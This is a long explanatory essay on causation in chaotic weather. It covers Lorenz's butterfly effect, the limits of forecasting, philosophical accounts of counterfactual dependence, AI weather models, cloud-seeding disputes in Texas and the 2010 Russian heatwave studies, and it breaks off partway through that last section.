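Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. He opened with two remarks that people who repeat the question usually leave out. If one flap can help produce a tornado, so can all the other flaps of that butterfly and of millions of others, and so can everything that people do. If a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. Lorenz thought that, over the years, tiny disturbances at most change the order in which weather events occur, without making tornadoes more or less common.

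Lorenz left open whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. One unconfirmed hypothesis was that a flap's influence spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air. He also doubted that the influence could cross the equator, because the tropical atmosphere behaves almost like a different fluid. Experiments on the atmosphere could not settle the question, since anyone who disturbs it never sees what it would have done undisturbed. Lorenz and his colleagues therefore relied on computer simulations, which they ran twice from slightly different starting points.

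Sensitive dependence alone leaves forecasters some hope. If errors double every three days, halving the errors in the observations adds three days to the forecast, and forecasters can always try to halve them again. But Lorenz had argued in a paper of 1969 that the atmosphere is less forgiving than this. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument using the boxes into which a weather model divides the atmosphere. In the best global models of the time they were about 10 kilometres wide, and a model treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the observations are perfect and the model forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the model's errors to smaller swirls of air, but errors in smaller swirls grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so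 on. Even with infinitely small boxes, the forecast would reach only

$$7\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

The limit arises because errors pass from small scales to large ones. Lorenz said in his talk that errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours or less. After a day or so they produce errors in the larger weather systems, and these errors then grow as if they had been there from the start. He considered this step less well established than the others. Palmer calls the resulting limit "the real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the chaos in Lorenz's well-known 1963 model of three equations. In that model, a forecast can reach any time ahead if the initial error is small enough.

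If the 1969 argument is right, nobody could have predicted three weeks in advance that it would rain on the farmer's field on Tuesday, no matter what network of instruments they used. But the rain could still have had causes, and someone could still have named some of them on Wednesday.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, said that whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, imply such a limit was an open question. They found support for the limit in simulations and in an analysis of actual forecasts, but only for disturbances much smaller than weather systems and much larger than the scales at which friction within the air dominates. They also found that the effect is present only some of the time. Forecasters can often tell when it is present by running a model many times, typically 50, from slightly different starting states.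 If the runs stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state.

### Friction

That evidence probably doesn't cover anything as small as a butterfly. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argued in *Butterfly effects* that a flap in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. In *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?*, Pielke writes that this friction turns the energy of moving air into heat at every scale, but dominates at about 0.1 to 10 millimetres. A flap stirs the air on a scale of about 10 millimetres, so its energy becomes heat almost at once, before it can grow. A thunderstorm in Brazil, by contrast, can affect the weather far away because it can gain energy from its surroundings faster than it loses it. Pielke and his co-authors do not know how large a disturbance has to be before it can do this.

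This objection concerns what happens to the energy of the flap, but the tornado gets its energy from the surrounding atmosphere. To succeed, the objection would have to show that the difference between an atmosphere with the flap and one without it dies out completely. Friction makes the difference far smaller, but it also leaves the air very slightly warmer than it would have been, so it is not obvious that the difference ever reaches zero.

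Palmer (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied that the objection was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the real butterfly effect. He cited *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024). Its results, from a simplified model of turbulence, suggest that random molecular motion can alter the largest eddies in the time they take to turn over a few times. If molecules can do that, a butterfly presumably can too. But the model is much simpler than the atmosphere, so the dispute about real butterflies remains open.

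Either way, the objection doesn't resolve most of the puzzle. Pielke and his co-authors say explicitly that sensitive dependence is a separate matter from the claim about butterflies. Anyone they convince can still ask whether a thunderstorm in Brazil caused a tornado in Texas a month later. Below, "the butterfly" means any disturbance large enough to survive friction but small enough that nobody noticed it.

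### Dependence without a change in probability

Suppose the physics works as Lorenz suspected, and a particular butterfly flapped its wings a month before a particular tornado. Park (2025), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that two standard tests for causation give opposite answers about whether the flap caused the tornado.

"The butterfly flapped" could describe any of a vast number of slightly different flaps, and "the butterfly did not flap" any of a vast number of ways of sitting still. Park holds the rest of the atmosphere at its exact actual state, $k$. Given $k$ and deterministic laws, each precise flap or way of sitting still either leads to the tornado or does not.

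In a chaotic system, the flaps that lead to the tornado are scattered finely among those that don't, like sprinkles in a biscuit. The same is true of the ways of sitting still. After enough time, the proportion of sprinkles is almost the same in both biscuits. If $F$ is the flap and $T$ the tornado, then

$$P(T \mid F, k) \approx P(T \mid \text{not } F, k) \approx P(T).$$

Physicists call the underlying property mixing, because a drop of ink spreads through a whole glass of water wherever it goes in. A butterfly's flap therefore doesn't change the probability of a tornado. This agrees with Lorenz's remark that a flap can prevent a tornado as easily as it can produce one.

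Once the tornado has happened, we can ask what would have followed if the butterfly had sat still. Changing anything that far back effectively redraws all the later weather at random, so the chance of this tornado would have been $P(T)$. If a tornado hits a given town on one afternoon in 100,000, then without the flap there would have been a 99.999 per cent chance of no tornado there that afternoon. Park points out that we accept ordinary counterfactuals on the same terms. We say that an ice cube left on the counter would melt, although physics allows a tiny chance that it would get colder instead. By that standard, the tornado would not have happened without the flap, so the flap was a but-for cause.

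So the tornado depends counterfactually on the flap, even though the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability. Philosophers have long studied cases of the reverse combination, such as a cock's crow, which is a good sign that sunrise is near even though the sun would rise without it.

Park also notes that an event can leave a probability unchanged for two different reasons. If John sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas, the sneeze doesn't affect the tornado's probability because no change to the sneeze could reach Texas in time to make a difference. The flap doesn't affect it because slight changes to the flap would make so much difference, some towards a tornado and some away from one. In either case, a statistician who compared many afternoons with and without the event would find no correlation with tornadoes.

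The counterfactual step oddly treats flapping and sitting still differently. The butterfly did flap and the tornado did follow, and on the usual logic of counterfactuals that is enough to make "if it had flapped, there would have been a tornado" true. If we judged that sentence by probability, as we judge the one about sitting still, it would fail, since the chance of the tornado given a flap is also one in 100,000. Park replies that counterfactuals are about departures from what actually happened, so they can reasonably treat the actual world as special. That seems a fair defence, but it means the dependence comes from the tornado's rarity as much as from anything about the flap. An afternoon of sunshine in the Mojave Desert does not depend on the flap in this way, because if the weather were rerun, it would almost certainly be sunny again. And nearly every other event in the atmosphere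 on the day of the flap passes the test as easily as the flap does.

### Causes that nobody can use

Park's case is awkward for philosophers who explain causation in terms of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says roughly that, on their view, if $C$ causes $E$, then manipulating $C$ in the right way changes $E$. James Woodward has developed the best-known current version. The butterfly seems to satisfy the formula, since a different flap would very probably have meant no tornado. Yet nobody could use flaps to protect Texas. Choosing whether to startle a butterfly doesn't change the odds of a tornado. To prevent one, we would have to control the exact motion of the butterfly's wings, know the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere and calculate the consequences a month ahead.

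Woodward also cares about stability, the range of background conditions under which a causal relation continues to hold. The link between one precise flap and one tornado has almost no stability. Park shows how easily such links break by citing the physicist Michael Berry's calculation about oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably change where the atoms collide.

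Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap caused the tornado. The word "cause" covers two ideas that nearly always go together: that the effect would not have happened otherwise, and that it would have differed in a predictable way. People learned to use the word in situations where both were true, so they have no established usage to follow when only the first is. This is a plausible explanation of why intelligent people disagree about the butterfly. Whether the tornado would have happened without the flap, and whether flaps make tornadoes more likely, are separate questions that still have answers, given the physics.

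However, a cause can be useful even when it shows no correlation with its effect. *When Dependence Disappears* describes an imaginary ecosystem that alternates between collapse and recovery, and in which the effect of predators on prey growth changes sign between the two phases. If an extra predator reduces growth by one unit during collapse and raises it by one unit during recovery, and the phases last equally long, the average effect is zero. An analyst with only the pooled data could conclude that predators do not matter. An ecologist who knows the current phase can predict what an extra predator will do and act on that prediction, but nobody can know the atmosphere well enough to do the same with a butterfly.

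### A sum that any number can flip

A similar argument took place on the forum LessWrong. *Does butterfly affect?*, a post by a researcher in complexity science, denies that a butterfly can cause a hurricane in any reasonable sense. It compares the butterfly to a speck of dust that falls into a pot of supercooled water (water still liquid below its freezing point) and makes the whole pot freeze. In an ordinary dusty room, another speck would have done the same a moment later, so blaming the first is misleading. The author proposes considering all the ways the world might have gone, including its constant background noise, and asking how much the butterfly changes the odds of a hurricane. Typically, its effect will be too small to distinguish from the noise.

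John Wentworth, whose argument for a few large causes appeared in the discussion of the farm, replied in the comments that supercooled water is not chaotic. It can change into a more stable state, and almost any disturbance will start the change. He suggested thinking instead about whether the sum of a long list of numbers is odd or even. Changing any one number from odd to even, or from even to odd, changes the result.

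Suppose there are a thousand whole numbers and a tornado occurs if their total is odd. Today the total is odd. All thousand numbers are but-for causes of the tornado, each with a degree of responsibility of 1, whereas no single factor in the farm model was a but-for cause of the rain. Now let coin tosses decide whether each number is odd or even. The total is then odd half the time, whether or not we fix any one number in advance. So the outcome depends on each number, but no single number affects its probability, which is the combination Park finds in the weather. A forecaster who knew 999 of the numbers would still have no better than even odds of predicting the tornado.

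The post's author replied that Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which the post relies on, compares a disturbance with the average over everything else that could have happened. Wentworth said that this would be an interventional analysis, not a counterfactual one. An interventional analysis would find that flaps have no effect on the number of tornadoes, but a counterfactual analysis may well find that this tornado would not have happened without this flap, with everything else fixed. Wentworth thought the real mistake was to single out one cause when any other was just as relevant, and by then the two largely agreed.

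The post does make a good point about noise that arrives after the flap. If some of it is due to chance in the strict sense, as with Lewis's radon atom, then nothing determines how it would have turned out without the flap. We would be choosing to hold it fixed, and the claim that the tornado depended on the flap would be only as well justified as that choice. Another commenter objected that noise is just a name for effects we can't calculate. That is a good reply if the world is deterministic, but not if the chance is real.

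### Coarser questions have steadier answers

Whether a tornado hits a particular house on Tuesday may depend on every butterfly in Brazil, but the explanation for why Texas gets tornadoes in spring does not. Slightly different starting conditions would have produced different tornadoes, but about as many of them. Lorenz similarly suggested that weekly rainfall totals and average temperatures may be predictable further ahead than the pattern of weather on each day.

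Garfinkel used foxes and rabbits to make the general argument in *Forms of Explanation*, the book with the Willie Sutton story. We could explain why a fox ate a rabbit by tracing the rabbit's path to the spot where a particular fox was waiting, or by saying that there were a lot of foxes. Suppose there are 20 foxes, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of catching the rabbit this season. The chance that some fox eats it is 96 per cent. Without the fox that actually caught it, the chance would still be 95 per cent, but with only two foxes it would be 28 per cent. The first explanation tells us why this fox ate the rabbit at that spot, but the second better explains why the rabbit got eaten at all. The second is also more stable in Woodward's sense, since it holds for many arrangements of foxes and rabbits.

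The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), argued that in some sciences this is the only kind of explanation people can expect. Natural selection explains how species come to fit their surroundings, and it rules out some things, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. But it cannot explain every detail of one species, because nobody could collect all the facts. Hayek thought economics was in the same position. He conceded that a theory that predicts only a pattern is harder to refute, because it rules out fewer possible observations.

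How coarse should an explanation be? Potochnik holds that it should show a causal pattern, by which she means a dependence together with the range of circumstances in which it holds. She starts from the requirement that the causes it cites should make the event about as probable as its full causal history did:

$$P(E \mid C_{\text{expl}}) \approx P(E \mid C).$$

Here $E$ is the event, $C$ is everything in its causal history and $C_{\text{expl}}$ is the part the explanation mentions. If the weather is deterministic, the full history gave Tuesday's tornado a probability of 1. Suppose warm, damp air and strong winds higher up gave the town a 1 per cent chance of being hit that day. An explanation that cites only those conditions falls far short of the requirement. But the usual spring weather makes the probability of "at least one tornado somewhere in Texas this spring" nearly 1, so a short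 explanation of that event is enough.

The same event can belong to more than one pattern. Potochnik's example is the Harris sparrow, whose flocks contain both dark and pale birds. Dark birds get more food but risk injury in fights with one another, while pale birds avoid injury by giving way. Game theory shows that a mixture of the two can be stable. A developmental biologist might ask instead how genes and surroundings combine to make a particular bird dark. Both explanations can be correct, and which one a scientist needs depends on the research. So moving to a coarser level reduces the number of explanations but doesn't always leave just one.

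The owner of the house could object that the question was about that house, not about Texas. The coarse explanation covers what matters for the rabbit, because being eaten by a different fox would have been no better. But if Tuesday's tornado had not formed, another one would almost certainly not have hit the same house. The coarse explanation therefore does not explain why the house was hit, and insisting that the owner should have asked a different question does not help.

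### Which small changes would have altered the weather

The owner can still get a partial answer if it does not go back too far. Park observes that a steep difference in temperature between the ground and the air above can explain a tornado, and that dense cloud and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico can explain that difference. Each earlier step needs a finer description of the atmosphere, eventually including details that nobody could measure. Over a few days, though, meteorologists can calculate which large features of the atmosphere a particular storm depended on.

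They first choose a single number to explain, $J$, such as the air pressure at the centre of a storm or the average temperature of a region. A forecast model calculates $J$ from a starting state $x$ that contains many millions of values. For small changes $\delta x_i$ to those values,

$$\delta J \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\,\delta x_i.$$

Each derivative measures how much the outcome would change per unit of change in one starting value. The adjoint method finds all the derivatives in one pass by working backwards from the outcome. Finding them by altering one value at a time and rerunning the forecast would take millions of runs.

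A model with two variables shows how this works. Let $a$ be how much warmer than normal a region is, and let $b$ be the strength of a disturbance upwind of it. Each day they change according to

$$a' = a + 3b, \qquad b' = 2b.$$

On the second day, the sensitivities of the region's final warmth to $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 0. One day earlier they are 1 and 3, because a unit of $b$ adds 3 to the next day's $a$. At the start they are 1 and $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 9$. The final warmth is therefore $a + 9b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the starting values, so a small change upwind affected it nine times as much as an equal change in the region itself.

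This also gives a way to choose among the countless changes that would have altered the outcome. If we measure the size of a change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in $a$ and $b$, the smallest change that would have left the region one degree cooler is to lower $a$ by $1/82$ and $b$ by $9/82$. The thousand equal factors on the farm could not provide such a definite answer. But this answer depends on how we compare a degree of warmth with a unit of disturbance, which the atmosphere does not determine.

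The traditional method works only for a few days ahead, because it assumes that effects stay proportional to their causes. AI weather models can avoid this limit. Engineers train them by calculating derivatives backwards through the network, and researchers can use the same calculation to adjust the starting weather, rerun the forecast and repeat. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to look for small changes to the starting state that would bring the forecast closer to what happened in the heatwave of June 2021, when the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 degrees Celsius. These changes reduced the error of the ten-day forecast over the region by more than 90 per cent. They helped about as much in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, and still did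 after the researchers removed their small-scale details. Forecasts improved up to about 23 days ahead.

In these models, the heatwave depended on broad features of the atmosphere ten days earlier, which helps anyone trying to explain it. But a larger study by the same researchers in 2025 gives some reason for caution. They adjusted the starting states of twice-daily GraphCast forecasts for the whole of 2020 and cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, with some skill remaining after 30 days. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the errors fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. Some of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than corrected errors in the description of the atmosphere.

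AI models may also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller than usual. The differences grew rapidly in a conventional physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's 1969 argument, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer suggests this is because errors at the smallest scales are already about as large as they can be in the data used to train AI models, so the data contain no examples of those errors growing. If GraphCast has the same weakness, its 23-day result is not evidence against Lorenz's limit, and an analysis using GraphCast would trace a heatwave to broad features of the weather even if tiny disturbances had mattered too.

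## Whether cloud seeding changed the rain: Texas ranchers in 1958 and the Texas flood of 2025

Cloud seeding is an attempt to change how much rain, snow or hail falls from a cloud by releasing small particles into it, usually of silver iodide. The seeding company records when and where its plane released the particles and how many grams it used, so finding out whether a flight changed the rain on a particular piece of land ought to be easier than tracing a tornado to a butterfly. At least twice, Texans have fought over whether seeding changed the rain. In the 1950s, ranchers accused pilots of taking their rain, and in 2025 some people blamed a seeding flight for a deadly flood.

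The usual method of cloud seeding is to release silver iodide into a cloud whose water droplets have stayed liquid well below freezing point (Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*). The silver iodide makes ice crystals form among the droplets, and the crystals grow until they are heavy enough to fall. Seeding adds no water, so it only works on a cloud that already holds enough.

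### The ranchers and the hail planes

Farmers around Fort Stockton in West Texas hired a company called Southwest Weather Research to protect their crops from hail. They believed the hailstorms formed over the Davis Mountains to the west, so the company's planes seeded clouds there, above other people's ranches. The ranchers went to court to stop the flights.

Eleven witnesses supported the ranchers, according to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas in *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Rounsaville* (1958). They generally agreed that a plane would arrive and spray a thunderhead they were confident would bring rain, and that within ten to twenty minutes only a wispy mist remained. Several said rain had already begun to fall and stopped once the plane started spraying. Another said that only half of a ranch got rain because of where the plane had flown.

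The expert witnesses all accepted that added particles, carried up to the freezing top of a cloud, help its moisture gather into drops heavy enough to fall. But one of them, Battle, thought that too many particles would spread the water among so many droplets that none would grow large enough. Two others, Quate and Moyer, denied this and said the flights would increase rain and prevent hail. They conceded that seeding could break up clouds with no potential for rain. This made their view hard to test against the ranchers' stories, since any cloud that vanished might never have produced rain.

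The company's theory of hail was close to Battle's theory of rain. In *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Jones*, Norvell (1959) summarised for the Texas Supreme Court the company's view that extra particles would produce smaller drops and ice pellets instead of destructive hailstones. The ranchers replied that the drops would be so small that rising warm air would carry them away. Both sides therefore thought that seeding made drops smaller, but disagreed about how much smaller.

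The trial judge believed the ranchers and issued a temporary injunction against the flights. The Court of Civil Appeals upheld most of it, writing that a landowner is entitled to "such precipitation as Nature deigns to bestow". But the court limited the ban to the airspace over the land of the eight ranchers whose property the evidence covered, a group that did not include Joe Rounsaville, whose name is on the case.

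Neither appeal established that the planes had deprived the ranchers of rain. The Court of Civil Appeals considered only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, and found that he had ample evidence for his decision. The Supreme Court agreed in July 1959, because the testimony conflicted and the injunction was meant only to keep things as they were until a full trial. Norvell described weather control as an activity "in its infancy" and said the courts had yet to consider the scientific problems fully.

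On several occasions, the witnesses compared a cloud before the plane came with the same cloud afterwards. To conclude that the plane made the difference, they also needed to know how often similar clouds broke up within twenty minutes when no plane was about. Neither opinion includes such a count. People may also remember a cloud that vanished behind a plane better than one that rained anyway. The story of the half-watered ranch offers a better comparison because it has the form Lipton's rule requires, with two neighbouring pieces of land on the same afternoon and a plane over only one. But the edge of a summer shower can easily cross a ranch without a plane.

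### Seventy grams of silver iodide

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River at Hunt, in the Texas Hill Country, rose 26 feet in 45 minutes. The flooding killed at least 139 people, 37 of them children, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School Class Helped Model July 4 Storm*. Many people online blamed Rainmaker, a Californian company that had seeded clouds in Texas two days earlier. Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* examined a strong version of the accusation, that the floods could not have happened without human interference, which would make seeding, or some other interference, a but-for cause.

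The flight took place near Runge in Karnes County on 2 July, between 1:01 and 1:21 p.m., according to a Dallas Express column that drew on the company's logs. The plane released 71.5 grams of silver iodide and 500 grams of table salt. KRDO reports that it seeded two small clouds. Estimates of the distance to the flooded area range from about 160 kilometres in The Star's *Blame it on the rainmaker* (2025) to about 240 in KRDO's report. The state regulator, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, investigated the flight records and put the distance at about 210 kilometres (130 miles). In its *Statement Regarding Cloud Seeding Operations In Karnes County On July 2, 2025* (2025), the department said that the seeded clouds had completely dissipated by 4 p.m. and that seeding did not contribute to the flood rains.

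Meteorologists gave several physical reasons for the same conclusion. *Weather Modification Played No Role in Texas Floods* cites Katja Friedrich as saying that seeding material usually stays in the air for two to four hours, whereas the flood came about a day and a half after the flight. Ken Leppert, a meteorologist quoted in East Idaho News' *No, weather modification did not cause the deadly flash floods in Texas*, pointed out that the storms responsible did not exist when the plane flew. The storms drew on the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry and on air with record or near-record water vapour, neither of which came from the plane. They also did so much damage because they barely moved, and Friedrich said that seeding affects how cloud particles grow but doesn't make thunderstorms stall.

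Cloud seeding would not have accounted for the flood even if the storm itself had been seeded. The climate scientist Daniel Swain told Science Feedback that seeding adds at most about 15 per cent to rainfall, and more typically about 5 per cent. KSAT's *Cloud seeding did not cause Hill Country flooding* (2025) estimates that seeding might have supplied 1.5 of the storm's 13 inches, in which case the other 11.5 inches would have fallen anyway.

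This is more than enough to reject the claim that the flight caused the flood. Some meteorologists also said that seeding played no role at all, which, taken literally, is harder to prove. If small disturbances spread as Lorenz thought, the flight may have slightly altered which valley got the heaviest rain, but so may every other flight over Texas that afternoon. A columnist wrote in MS NOW's *The EPA is trying to fight cloud seeding conspiracy theories* that people might as well blame a butterfly in Brazil, a comparison that is probably more exact than the columnist intended.

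### What seeding trials have measured

The Texas flood was an easy case because the seeding flight was so far away and so long before the flood. The effect of seeding is much harder to determine when a plane seeds a suitable cloud and rain falls from it an hour later. Researchers have mostly studied this effect by comparing many seeded days with many unseeded ones.

*The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment*, by Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, reports one of the most careful of these trials, which ran in northern Israel from 2013 to 2020. Staff first decided whether a day was suitable, using conditions such as wind direction, cloud-top temperature and a forecast of at least 2 millimetres of rain. Because they decided this before opening a sealed envelope with the day's seeding instruction, they could not save the most promising days for seeding. On seeding days they burned silver iodide on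 aircraft and in 16 ground generators. The plan included 36 rain gauges in the main target area, and the statisticians used forecast rainfall to allow for some of the natural variation between days.

Seeded days had 1.8 per cent more rain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from an 11 per cent decrease to a 16 per cent increase. The organisers stopped the trial a year early, and Israel's Water Authority gave up routine seeding. Two earlier randomised experiments there had found statistically significant increases of 15 per cent in the 1960s and 13 per cent in the 1970s. Pollution or a changing climate may have weakened the effect since then. The new trial could also easily have missed an increase of 5 per cent. The organisers had calculated that they would need about 300 experimental units, each a day or two long, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a 20 per cent increase.

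A trial in Wyoming had similar trouble. High Country News reports that 154 storms in six winters were cold enough for seeding, but only 118 were moist enough, and researchers discarded 18 of those because of contamination. The remaining 100 were too few to give a statistically significant result. SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research* reports that Roy Rasmussen, a scientist on the project, nevertheless estimated that seeding increased precipitation from suitable storms by 5 to 15 per cent. He used several kinds of evidence, including computer models.

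Friedrich and colleagues studied cloud seeding in Idaho in January 2017, during a project called SNOWIE, without randomising it. On three days, an aircraft released silver iodide while flying back and forth along a track about 50 kilometres long, at right angles to the wind. Radar then showed lines of snowfall drifting downwind, which the researchers could follow from the seeding until the snow reached the ground.

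The clearest case was 20 January, when the natural clouds were producing almost no snow. A gauge at Silver Creek collected the equivalent of 0.28 millimetres of water in 38 minutes as two merged lines passed over it, and nothing before or afterwards. From the radar, the researchers estimated that 86 minutes of seeding produced about 241,000 cubic metres of water that day, an average of only 0.13 millimetres over the 1,838 square kilometres where it fell.

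The results from the other days were less clear. On 31 January, one gauge at Silver Creek recorded an extra 0.25 millimetres while the lines passed, but a second gauge at the same site showed no noticeable increase. The researchers also concede that the clouds might have produced some snow without seeding. Still, their measurements revealed much more about the snow on 20 January than the Israeli trial did about the rain on any one day.

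### From an average to one rainy day

Suppose a very large randomised trial finds rain on 50 per cent of unseeded days and 55 per cent of seeded days. A plane seeds the clouds over a farm on Tuesday, and it rains. What is the chance that the seeding caused this rain?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome that followed a cause would not have occurred without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. For a dry, unseeded day, that is the chance that seeding would have brought rain. Both are probabilities of counterfactual dependence in a single case.

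To see what the trial implies, assume that for each day there is a fact about whether it would rain with seeding and whether it would rain without. Let $a$ be the share of days on which it would rain either way, $s$ the share on which it would rain only if seeded, $u$ the share on which it would rain only if unseeded, and $n$ the share on which it would rain in neither case. Because chance decides which days to seed, the seeded and unseeded days contain the same mixture. The trial therefore gives

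$$a + s = 0.55, \qquad a + u = 0.50, \qquad a + s + u + n = 1.$$

On a seeded day with rain, the rain was due to seeding if the day belongs to the share $s$. The probability of necessity is therefore

$$PN = \frac{s}{a+s} = \frac{s}{0.55}.$$

We can't calculate $s$ exactly from the trial, because nobody can observe the same day both seeded and unseeded, but we can find its limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $s = 0.05 + u$. Since $u$ cannot be negative, $s$ is at least 0.05, and the probability of necessity is at least $0.05/0.55$, or about 9 per cent. The days that would be dry without seeding make up $s + n = 0.50$, so $s$ is at most 0.50, and the probability of necessity is at most $0.50/0.55$, or about 91 per cent.

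Both extremes fit the trial perfectly, as a count of 100 days makes clear:

| What the weather would do | Days at the lower limit | Days at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain either way | 50 | 5 |
| Rain only if seeded | 5 | 50 |
| Rain only if unseeded | 0 | 45 |
| Dry either way | 45 | 0 |

In both columns, it would rain on 55 of the 100 days if a plane seeded on all of them and on 50 if it seeded on none. Seeding makes a difference on 5 days at the lower limit and on 95 at the upper limit, where it prevents rain almost as often as it brings it.

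The probability of sufficiency is $s/(s+n) = s/0.50$, so it lies between 10 and 100 per cent. For other trials, if $p_1$ is the share of seeded days with rain and $p_0$ the share of unseeded days with rain, the limits on the probability of necessity are

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1, \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

The lower limit, when positive, is the same fraction that climate scientists use for the share of a heatwave's risk due to warming. It exceeds one half only if rain is more than twice as common with seeding as without. This matters in a civil court, which usually asks whether a cause more likely than not made the difference.

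A larger trial would measure the 50 and 55 per cent rates more precisely, but the range from 9 to 91 per cent would remain. Even if seeding had no average effect, and it rained on half of all days with or without it, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The ranchers complained that seeding had kept their land dry. In the trial where it rains on 50 per cent of unseeded days and 55 per cent of seeded days, 45 per cent of seeded days are dry. Without seeding, it could have rained on none of those dry days, all of them, or any share in between. So even proof that seeding increases rain on average would not, by itself, have refuted a rancher's claim that seeding stopped a particular thunderhead from producing rain.

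### What would narrow the range

Knowing how seeding works can help a great deal in estimating the probability of necessity. If seeding never prevents rain, then $u = 0$, and the probability is exactly $0.05/0.55$, or about 9 per cent. Quate and Moyer claimed something close to this when they testified that seeding could not destroy a promising rain cloud. If Battle was right that it sometimes does, the figure could be higher, because seeding would then have to bring rain on more days to produce the same average. The dispute about droplet size therefore affects how much credit seeding deserves even when rain falls.

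Observations of the day itself can also narrow the range. Suppose forecasters can tell that on 45 of every 100 days a strong front will bring rain with or without seeding. On the other 55 days, it must therefore rain 5 times without seeding and 10 times with it. Seeding must cause the rain on at least 5 of those 10 wet days and could cause it on all of them. The chance that seeding caused Tuesday's rain is therefore zero if there was a strong front that day, and between 50 and 100 per cent if there wasn't. Even if we don't know whether there was a strong front, the overall range narrows from between 9 and 91 per cent to between 9 and 18 per cent.

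Radar can provide a comparison within a single storm. On 20 January in Idaho, snow fell along the lines where the wind had carried the silver iodide, while the air beside them produced almost none. Because the unseeded air was nearby at the same time, it differed from the seeded air in far fewer ways than one day differs from another. The probability that the snow at Silver Creek would not have fallen without seeding was therefore probably close to 1, although a randomised trial of the same flights might well have found no effect. For the Texas flood, the lifetime of the particles and the distance from the flight show, again without a trial, that the corresponding probability was close to zero.

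When the seeded cloud has no such neighbour, researchers can simulate the same storm without seeding. A class at the University of Texas at Austin used the same method to study another possible influence on the 2025 flood, the temperature of the Gulf of Mexico. The students first had to reproduce the actual storm, including a small rotating circulation that formed over the Hill Country at the right time. They then reran the model with different surface conditions. Edward Vizy and Kerry Cook estimated that rainfall over Central Texas could have been 5 to 8 per cent higher if the Gulf had been at its average temperature for the time of year. The Gulf was warmer than usual, which weakened the wind that feeds such storms.

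A simulation of seeding would be harder to trust, because the effect is small and any change to the starting conditions can shift where storms form. Researchers would need many pairs of runs, with and without the silver iodide, to separate its effect from those shifts. They would also need a model that represents how the particles turn droplets into ice. Bart Geerts, who studies cloud seeding at the University of Wyoming, told Science Feedback that his group has such a model. With some funding, he said, they could estimate any remaining effect of Rainmaker's flight and what would have happened if planes had seeded the flood storm. He expected both effects to be very small.

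## The Russian heatwave of 2010: why two studies gave different answers

Cloud-seeding researchers can compare seeded clouds with unseeded ones, but there is only one Earth, so researchers who want to know whether global warming caused a heatwave have to estimate what the weather would have been like without the warming. July 2010 was by far western Russia's hottest July on record, more than 5 degrees Celsius above the long-term average for the month. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that 55,000 people died, that the year's harvest fell by a quarter and that the economy lost more than 15 billion dollars. In 2011, two groups of climate scientists published explanations that seemed to contradict each other. One found that the heatwave was mainly natural, and the other that July 2010 would probably not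 have set a record without global warming.

### The blocked weather and the warming trend

In the first study, *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011), Dole, Hoerling and colleagues examined a large region roughly centred on Moscow. They traced the heat to a block, an area of high pressure that stays in place for weeks and keeps other weather out. The block drew subtropical air northwards and kept the sky clear, and dry soil probably made the heat worse. On average, the region's ten hottest Julys from 1880 to 2009 had a similar but weaker pattern.

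Dole and his colleagues then looked for anything outside the atmosphere that might have made the block or the heat likely. They found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures, which had fallen by about 0.1 degrees between 1880 and 2009. They also ran two models of the atmosphere 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and another 50 times each with average conditions for 1971 to 2000. On average, the 2010 conditions had only a weak effect, which didn't resemble the heatwave. But a few runs did produce a similar block, which suggests that the atmosphere can produce one by itself. Forecasts started in early June gave no sign of the heatwave. Only those started in late June, when a block had already formed, shifted towards heat.

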